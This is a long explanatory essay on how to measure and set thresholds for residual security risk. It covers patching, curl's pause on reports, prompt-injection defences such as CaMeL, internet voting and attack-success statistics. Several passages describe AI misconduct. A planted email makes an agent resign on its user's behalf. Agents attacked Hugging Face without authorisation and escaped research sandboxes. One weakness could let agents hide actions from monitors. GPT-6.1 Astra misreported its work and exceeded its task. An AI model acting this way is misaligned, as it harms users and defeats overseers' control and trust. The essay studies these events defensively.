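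In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues compared two risks that change after a patch is released. The risk from a bad patch falls as other people install it and report problems, while the risk of attack rises. The researchers suggested waiting 10 or 30 days, based on the records they collected. Their data are much too old to set a deadline now, because attackers have become faster, but the clinic can still compare the two risks.

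Suppose an update has a 2 percent chance of stopping the booking system for a day, at a cost of $5,000, and the clinic could avoid this by waiting a week to see whether others report problems. Waiting would save $100 on average. If the extra week adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1,000,000 breach, waiting would also cost $1,000 on average, so the clinic should install the update at once. If the update fixes a flaw in the office printer, the added chance of such a breach might be only one in a million. Waiting would then cost $1 on average, so the clinic should wait.

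### Protection while a fix waits

A compensating control can make a longer wait tolerable. Pinto recommends segmentation, which means dividing a network so that each computer can reach only those it needs. The clinic could keep the medical records on a separate network and let its web server contact only the booking database. An attacker who took over the server could then read bookings, but would need another way to reach the records.

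Suppose segmentation stops three out of four attacks on the website from reaching anything valuable. If each flaw stays open for 30 days, the clinic would then have an average of about 0.25 dangerous flaws open at any time. Without segmentation, it would have to fix every flaw in about a week to get the same result.

FedRAMP accepts this reasoning. If a cloud provider reduces its exposure to a flaw so that attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet, it no longer has to repair the flaw fully by the original deadline. The provider has to keep the control in place, because the flaw would still be there if somebody reopened the connection.

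Controls that work without human action have become more valuable. One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which installs ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No receptionist or administrator can respond that quickly, but segmentation blocks connections without waiting for a person to act. Segmentation can be bypassed if the clinic's web server and medical records are virtual machines on one physical computer, because an attacker who controls the software that runs both can reach the records without crossing the network.

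### curl's month without reports

The first stages of the cycle depend on a limited number of people. Stenberg explains that curl's maintainers took their July 2026 break from vulnerability reports because the reports had left them no room for other work. The project told people to come back in August.

The project also assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws, and the rules for this require a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg decided to risk missing that deadline because a higher body in the CVE system could step in, and no such case arose. Paying customers kept their support throughout. No new company signed up for support, which he takes to mean that commercial users weren't worried. They may also not have heard about the pause or known that their products contain curl.

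The pause added a month to the exposure window for a flaw that somebody found on 1 July. A month is short compared with the six years or more that a typical curl flaw had already gone unnoticed. But it matters more now because separate groups often find the same flaw within days of each other, and one of them may be hostile. When reporting resumed, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he said he would be surprised if they had. The serious flaw that prompted October's early release was discovered in September, so the pause probably didn't delay its repair.

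He calls the month possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and several other open-source projects followed its example. The alternative may be worse for users, since exhausted volunteers make mistakes or leave. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem in economic terms, as demand for attention that exceeds what projects can supply, and mentions another reporting programme that closed because of its backlog. A threshold based on repair times therefore has to account for who does the repairs. The clinic's vendor can promise to fix a flaw in curl within three days of a new release, but not the date of that release.

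### Retraining a browser agent

OpenAI applies a similar cycle to Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click links and write emails for the user. In December 2025 the company described how it searches for prompt injections before outsiders find them:

1. A language model acts as the attacker. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that work.
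2. The attacker writes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It gets back a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and uses this to improve the attack.
3. OpenAI retrains the agent against the attacks that succeeded, and uses what it has learned to improve the safeguards around the model.
4. It releases the retrained agent and starts again.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent reads the planted email and resigns on the user's behalf. After the update, the agent recognises the email as an injection and alerts the user.

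OpenAI has two advantages over curl. Its own attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers normally can't, so it has a fair chance of finding an attack first. OpenAI also runs the model on its own computers and can replace it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything.

But retraining only makes the agent less likely to obey injections that resemble the ones in its training. An attacker can try others, so the flaw isn't closed as it would be by correcting a line of code. Calculations of exposure windows assume that each flaw is eventually fixed, and a vulnerability to prompt injection may never be. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It gave no figure for how much the update had reduced successful attacks.

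The company therefore also relies on compensating controls. It advised people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, and to give it narrow tasks instead of a general instruction to deal with their email. In February 2026 it added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT for people at high risk of attack. The mode turns off some features and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that attackers have fewer ways to extract private data through injected instructions.

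## The view that some uses should be refused or restricted

A browser agent that stays logged out of its user's accounts can do less harm but also less work. Some engineers think system owners should accept this tradeoff much more often. They hold that no remaining risk of a failure is acceptable if nobody could undo the failure or say how large it might be. Every complex system carries some risk, so in such cases the owner has to drop the use or restrict it until people could limit and repair the worst failure.

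Cost calculations and fast repairs don't help much with such failures. The clinic can weigh a $5,000 outage against the cost of preventing it, but it can't calculate an expected loss if the loss has no known upper limit. And repairing flaws while the system is in use works only if the owner can still make repairs after the first successful attack.

### Voting over the internet

Elections provide a well-studied example. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by an expert committee that examined American elections, advises officials not to let anyone return a marked ballot over the internet, including by email or fax. The committee wanted this to remain the rule until "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" exist. It gave several reasons:

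- Nobody can be certain what software a computer is running. As with Thompson's corrupt compiler, an attacker who controls a layer beneath the voting program can make the computer run a false one. Voters' own phones and laptops may also be less well protected than election officials' machines.
- An attacker can flood the system with traffic to stop people from voting in time. Services that filter out such traffic usually have to decrypt everything first, on computers they share with other customers.
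- People vote anonymously and only once, which makes it hard to identify a miscast vote and correct it.

This anonymity makes voting harder to protect than banking. If a thief empties an account, the customer sees that the money is gone, and the bank can refund it. A voter whose laptop has changed her vote sees nothing unusual, and officials can't look up what she chose without breaking the secrecy of the ballot.

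The committee did not object to computers that count paper ballots, because officials can check the count afterwards. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the chance of missing a wrong result falls below a limit set in advance. Several hundred ballots can be enough for an election with tens of millions of ballots. The committee also allowed officials to send out blank ballots online. It restricted only the step that would remove the paper record, because officials need that record to recover from an attack.

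Supporters of internet voting reply that it is convenient, may raise turnout, and suits people who already bank online. Estonia gives its citizens digital identity cards, and about half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. An Estonian who votes online under pressure can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. The evidence on turnout is weaker, and the National Academies quote two RAND analysts who found an initial increase in some places but no clear lasting effect.

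Supporters also have a technical reply, called end-to-end verifiability:

1. The system encrypts the vote and gives the voter a receipt that hides her choice.
2. She may cancel the ballot and make the system reveal what it encrypted, then cast a new one. The system can't predict which ballots voters will test. If they test one in a hundred at random, a system that alters 1,000 ballots escapes detection with a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.
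3. Officials publish all the receipts after the polls close, and she checks that hers is among them.
4. Anyone can repeat the published calculation to confirm that the encrypted votes produce the announced result.

This largely answers the worry that fraud would go unnoticed. The committee thought such methods were necessary but not sufficient for secure internet voting. They cannot recover votes that a flood of traffic stopped people from casting. Dishonest voters could also claim that the system had changed their votes, and enough of these claims might destroy confidence in the result before experts could disprove them. An authority that detects fraud can rerun the election, but a rerun is expensive and the losing side may not accept it.

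Opponents of internet voting have not changed their minds since. Verified Voting's *Consensus Studies Examining Internet Voting* (2024), a list compiled by a campaign group, concludes that internet voting "always comes up short" when assessed.

### An email assistant with fewer powers

David C similarly advises that language models may not be suitable for systems where the remaining risk of prompt injection is unacceptable. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

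The clinic can use an assistant it doesn't fully trust by using ordinary code to restrict what the assistant can do, so that the limits hold even if the model follows every hidden instruction in its input.

One rule is never to combine private data, text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. The developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, because an attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection. The clinic's assistant has all three, and removing any one of them has a price:

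- Without access to bookings, it can tell people the opening hours but can't tell a patient when her appointment is.
- Without incoming email, it can work only from what receptionists type, so they have to read every message themselves.
- Without a way to send anything, it can only prepare drafts. The clinic would also have to stop drafts from loading pictures from outside addresses, since a request for a picture can carry data with it.

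The rule protects confidentiality but not integrity. An assistant that can't send anything out could still follow a stranger's instruction to cancel the day's appointments.

Reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading does protect the appointments, because an assistant reading a patient's email can see and move only that patient's bookings. But anyone can forge a sender's address, so the clinic would have to make patients log in before writing. A hospital that wants to move a patient's appointment has no account, so a receptionist would have to deal with its letter. The assistant could also hardly summarise the morning's inbox and then act on it, because after reading forty people's emails it would keep only the rights that all forty share.

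A third approach separates planning from reading. David C points to an early design of this kind from Google and ETH Zurich, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to find Mrs Shah's email and offer her a free appointment on the day she prefers:

1. A planning model sees only the receptionist's request. It writes a short program that lists the steps, before any model has read the email.
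2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the preferred day.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks the clinic's rules, which might forbid sending a booking to an address that appeared in the text of an email.

A hidden instruction in the email could make the second model return the wrong day, but it couldn't add a step to the program. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. AgentDojo's tasks are simulated and include handling email and making bank payments.

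If the clinic could no longer automate the same share of its 200 daily emails, receptionists would have to handle 14 more a day. At three minutes each, this would take 42 minutes, compared with 100 minutes to approve every reply. The real loss could be much larger, because patients' emails are themselves requests. The clinic can write a fixed plan for common requests, such as moving an appointment, but a planning model that never reads the email can't plan for an unusual one. CaMeL also doesn't stop a malicious email from producing a false summary that misleads the receptionist.

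### Failures that allow no second attempt

Restrictions of this kind limit the harm because the clinic can list what its assistant is able to do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argues that nobody can limit a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, in this way for ever. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his argument from a podcast interview:

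1. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs, and to go on having none for a century or more.
2. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. (Yampolskiy left this step unstated.)
3. Formal verification can approach certainty but not reach it, especially for a system that changes its own code or stores parts of it elsewhere.
4. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but an AI that destroyed humanity would leave nobody to try again.

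He concludes that permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

Yampolskiy's requirement of no bugs is stricter than his conclusion needs, since only a bug that leads to an unrecoverable failure matters. But even a 1 percent yearly chance of such a failure, if it stays constant, adds up to about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a century. If the yearly chance instead halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. His argument therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk as AI systems become more capable.

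Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks very capable AI will arrive gradually, so safety measures can develop alongside it. He expects well-behaved AI systems to defend people against harmful ones, much as spam filters block unwanted email, and he notes that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs. This historical evidence is weakened by the fact that it comes entirely from dangers that people survived.

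Koçak and colleagues find that the two men disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, but not about values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. The researchers also used language models to compare about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments from the podcast's guests. About two thirds of the basic disagreements were over causes or forecasts, and 11 percent were over values. Guests on one podcast may not represent experts in general, but the result suggests that evidence could settle part of the dispute.

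### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

AI companies have so far been able to try again after their failures. Several failures in 2026 were serious enough that the companies stopped some of their own work. In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by no longer running its frontier models on its research computers for any work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed this work to resume case by case. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research environments, strengthen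 them and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Before proceeding, it required smaller runs to show how the models behave, confirm that the safeguards work, and provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models follow their developers' intentions. It did not publish a figure for how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

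The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again suspended training and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and that they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

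OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

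During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

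The decision applied to one version of the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November.

### Anthropic's halted tests and delayed training

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) mentions a November document in which Anthropic reported tightening its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspending some tests that gave models internet access.

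Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, and that smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

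People outside these companies have little way to check such claims. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, points out that nobody else saw Anthropic's original date and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. The developer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI faced similar doubts in August. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, relays the suspicion that a company could cite safety as its reason for pausing a training run that was simply going badly.

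In early December 2026, OpenAI was training again and Anthropic's next pretraining run was still on hold. Exame relays an Axios report in which employees of both companies say some unreleased models have become harder to control and may never reach the public. The companies are debating whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones, but neither has announced such a decision. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping a model inside would not remove the danger. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents in OpenAI's own tests.

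### What refusal costs

Refusing a use can also do harm. If online voting is refused, a voter abroad may be unable to return a paper ballot in time. If the clinic bans its AI assistant, a receptionist might paste patients' emails into a public chatbot on her phone, where none of the clinic's restrictions apply. Anyone who proposes to refuse a use should therefore compare that use with what people would do instead.

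If a careful developer holds back from building frontier AI, a less careful one may build it instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, such as in medicine, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company that paused for long could lose its lead.

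Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports that OpenAI might adjust the requirements in its safety framework if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

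Amodei's argument depends on his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. But thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, so the dispute is mainly about more capable systems.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks success probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate, and if China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

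An election authority's refusal binds everyone who votes in its elections, but an AI company can refuse only for itself. If Yampolskiy is right about irreversible failures, a competitor's mistake could harm that company's customers as badly as the company's own mistake would. Amodei now wants legislation that would let a regulator stop any company from releasing a model that proves too dangerous.

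## Can the remaining risk be measured well enough to set a threshold?

A regulator can't sensibly stop a model for being too dangerous without some way of telling how dangerous it is. Similarly, the clinic needs the probability of a breach to work out how much protection pays for itself, and an evaluator has to judge how hard a product is to attack in order to grade it. Sceptics think nobody can measure security well enough for such decisions. Other researchers reply that people already measure parts of it and can check the results against what attackers do.

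### Claims that no observation can refute

Suppose nobody has broken into the clinic's booking site in five years. The site may be secure, or attackers may not have tried yet. A single break-in would show that it was insecure, but no number of quiet years would show that it is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, builds an argument on this asymmetry:

1. A system is secure if it will avoid certain bad outcomes. Nobody can observe this, because the bad outcome may still lie ahead.
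2. Suppose an expert claims that every password of fewer than eight characters is insecure. To refute her, someone would have to find a short password that is secure.
3. Nobody can observe that a password is secure, so no evidence can refute the expert, even if she is wrong.

Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the expert either, since somebody might guess it tomorrow.

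A single successful attack refutes the claim that a set of measures is enough. New evidence can therefore lead people to add a measure but never to drop one, so the rules accumulate. In Herley's example, a user who follows the advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

The milder claim that a measure "improves security" is also hard to refute. A measure may make no visible difference until an attack occurs, just as lifeboats don't help passengers unless the ship sinks. Some attacks are so rare that a fair comparison of users with and without the measure would need millions of users over several years.

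Mathematical proofs don't avoid the problem. A proof of security assumes that attackers can't do certain things, such as solve a hard mathematical problem quickly, and a successful attack can show that this assumption is wrong. But a proof that a measure is necessary has to assume what attackers can do, and no observation could show that this assumption is too pessimistic.

As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. For example, the clinic's vendor might claim that, among clinics with login pages open to the internet, those that require a code from the user's phone will have fewer stolen accounts within a year. The claim is wrong if both groups have the same number of stolen accounts.

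A threshold can take the same form. People can test whether more than 1 percent of the clinics that use the booking software have a breach this year, but not whether the software is "secure" with no time limit. Herley's argument is therefore much stronger against open-ended rules than against measurement. He finds probabilities very useful in practice, provided analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and money. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample leading to a better claim.

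*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), by Vilhelm Verendel, reviewed attempts to quantify security from 1981 to 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and reliability engineering, along with assumptions that might not hold for attackers, and had seldom compared the results with data from systems in use.

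In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack objected that Verendel's hypothesis was too broad. Nobody can represent a person's health correctly with numbers, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all security measurement, but it doesn't show that a particular untested method works. Verendel's review predates most of the data that could be used to test such a method.

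### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose a tester makes n random attempts to break the system and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper limit on p of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

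| Trials without a success | 95 percent upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6. A single success also raises the limit, so a tester who sees one needs more than three million trials to claim a limit of one in a million.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If the computer only just meets this requirement, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

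Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In an earlier experiment, removing the first few bugs from a program had reduced its failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs for the program to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

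Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what somebody should believe after a period without failures. They show that an observer who knows nothing else about a program, and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 hours but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer must see a billion hours without a failure before giving the program even odds of lasting another billion. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of another million must already practically believe, before the test begins, that the program will last that long.

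Other evidence, such as a simple design, a proof, or the developer's record with similar products, can justify part of that belief. Littlewood and Strigini think such evidence helps only modestly. If a method has produced a good system ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should give it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system won't be good, which is far higher than a one in a billion risk of failure.

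The obstacle is less severe than it was. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. With longer tests, more of the doubt concerns the test itself, such as whether the program that marks the answers can recognise every wrong one. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

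The clinic doesn't need a one in a billion failure rate, and a few thousand trials might be enough for some of its decisions. The bigger problem is that the rule of three applies only to trials drawn in the same way as the events the clinic wants to predict. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. Attackers are the most extreme case, because they look for inputs that the testers didn't think of.

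Suppose the vendor sends the clinic's AI assistant three million invented emails, and none of them extracts a patient's booking. The vendor can claim a success rate below about one in a million for emails of the kind it invented. If all of them were in English, the vendor has learned little about how the assistant handles emails in Welsh. If an attacker discovers that emails in Welsh work half the time, he can succeed at that rate despite the three million trials.

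### Predictions that people have checked

Some security measurements have passed tests against later events. The best documented is probably EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. Its forecasts can be tested across many flaws, though one flaw's outcome can't show whether a 10 percent forecast was right. If the forecasts are accurate, attackers should exploit about 100 of every 1,000 flaws given a 10 percent chance.

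FIRST, the association of incident response teams that publishes EPSS, tested the third version of the system on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in the following 30 days. An organisation that repaired only the flaws with a forecast chance of exploitation of 10 percent or more would have repaired 2.7 percent of the total and covered 63 percent of those that attackers tried to exploit. If it had instead repaired the flaws with a severity score of 7 or more, it would have covered 82 percent, but would have had to repair 57 percent of the total.

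This is the kind of evidence that Verendel found missing. It supports a threshold for deciding which flaws to repair first, but not one for the clinic's overall risk, because EPSS makes no forecast for unreported flaws and its makers can count only the attacks that somebody's sensors detect.

In 2016, Sasha Romanosky of RAND analysed more than 12,000 cyber incidents from a database that insurers use. Among the data breaches with a known cost, the median was $170,000 but the average was $5.87 million. A few very large losses account for most of the average, so a clinic that asked five neighbours what their breaches had cost would probably get a figure far too low for an annual loss estimate. Most of the records gave no cost, and those incidents may differ from the rest.

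Insurers can also use claims to see which customers are at greater risk. The insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that businesses with a certain type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. Coalition compared real outcomes, as Herley recommends. The firewall may not have caused the whole difference, because a business that leaves one exposed may be careless in other ways. An insurer can still use the figure to set premiums, but the clinic can't assume that replacing its firewall would cut its risk by four fifths.

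Another approach is to measure how much effort an attack takes. A 1996 *Conference Report* describes an experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden in which students tried to break into a computer system while researchers recorded their effort. A breach took about four hours on average. The experiment shows that researchers can measure attack effort, but a figure for students doesn't apply to criminals or to a different system.

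Bounties put a price on that effort. Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that a vendor could offer a growing reward for a flaw in its product. If nobody claims a $100,000 reward, finding a flaw probably costs more than that. The iPhone is among the best protected products, and in 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into one without the owner's knowledge, compared with a top price of $3 million in 2019.

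These prices suggest that new attacks on phones have become harder to find, though rising demand from governments could also explain part of the increase. The prices are a poor guide to the risk for one clinic. A thief who expects to make $20,000 from the clinic won't buy a $5 million exploit, but he may use an old one that costs nothing and still works because the clinic hasn't installed an update. A buyer can also use the same exploit on many victims.

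A bounty also tests only one version of a system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype filters, meaning one that works on a whole range of forbidden questions. None of the 183 people who tried found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. The prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic changed it. When the company opened the new version to the public in February 2025, somebody found a universal jailbreak within a week.

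Fuzzing provides a more exact estimate, because a fuzzer can record which parts of the code its random inputs reach. Suppose that a fuzzer has run ten million inputs, and that 20 parts of the program have each been reached by only one input. A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking gives the chance that the next input reaches a new part as about 20 in ten million, or two in a million. If all undiscovered flaws lie in parts the fuzzer hasn't reached, the chance that the next input reveals a flaw can't be higher than this.

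Marcel Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found in 2021 that modern fuzzers distort the estimate because they use inputs that reach new code to create similar ones, so their trials are no longer independent draws from one source. Even a corrected estimate wouldn't give the chance that an attacker using a different tool finds a flaw. The estimate is most useful for deciding when more hours with the same fuzzer are no longer worthwhile.

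### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Developers of AI systems usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed for a stated attacker and number of attempts. The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Butler and Finelli use the same formula for software that receives a stream of inputs. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. Sending a hundred emails to the clinic's assistant costs almost nothing.

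The clinic can work backwards from its threshold to the amount of testing required. If it wants no more than a 1 percent chance that any of a hundred malicious emails succeeds, each email can have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, the vendor would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack to support a claim that the rate is that low, and the trials would have to resemble real attacks.

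Real attempts are seldom independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in November 2025, shows how much this can matter. It reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that the model would read:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
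| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some targets are easier than others. As an extreme example, suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1 percent, but even a hundred attempts at every task would succeed on only about one task in ten. The average can also understate the risk. An owner whose assistant performs the weak task faces a success rate ten times the average, and an attacker who learns from his failures may improve with each attempt.

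The setting matters as well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reports tests with an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses:

| Setting | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model operates a computer through its screen | No | 1 | 17.8% |
| Model operates a computer through its screen | No | 200 | 78.6% |
| Model operates a computer through its screen | Yes | 200 | 57.1% |
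| Model writes code | No | 200 | 0% |

The same model was therefore very resistant in one job and easy to defeat in another. A clinic that read only the coding result might wrongly conclude that it was safe to let the model click through its booking system unsupervised. The results for 200 attempts, though reported with decimals, are also less precise than they look. They equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the 57 percent result would be compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 82 percent.

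Public competitions bring in more varied attackers. In 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a contest in which people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which would be hard to guess from the overall success rate.

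The Institute also measures how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological questions in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve, since experts from the same organisation attacked both models. But the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and a seven-hour delay would do little to stop someone willing to spend a week.

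A low attack success rate may also just mean that the attacks were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues report that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attacker, the number of attempts, the setting and the definition of success are the same. Anthropic's figures of 78.6 and 57.1 percent meet this condition, so the difference between them is a fair measure of what the extra safeguards added in that test. Gray Swan's test also allows a comparison between developers. After 100 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 92.0 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 63.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.5.

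By contrast, the single-attempt rates of 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5 and 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6 don't show that the newer model was worse, because the attackers and tasks were different. None of these figures gives the probability that the clinic will suffer a breach this year, which also depends on how many people attack it and how skilled they are. The clinic can set a more modest threshold, for example by refusing to buy any assistant if more than one attack succeeds against it in a specified test, but the choice of test would matter as much as the number of successful attacks allowed.

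### Arguments in place of a single number

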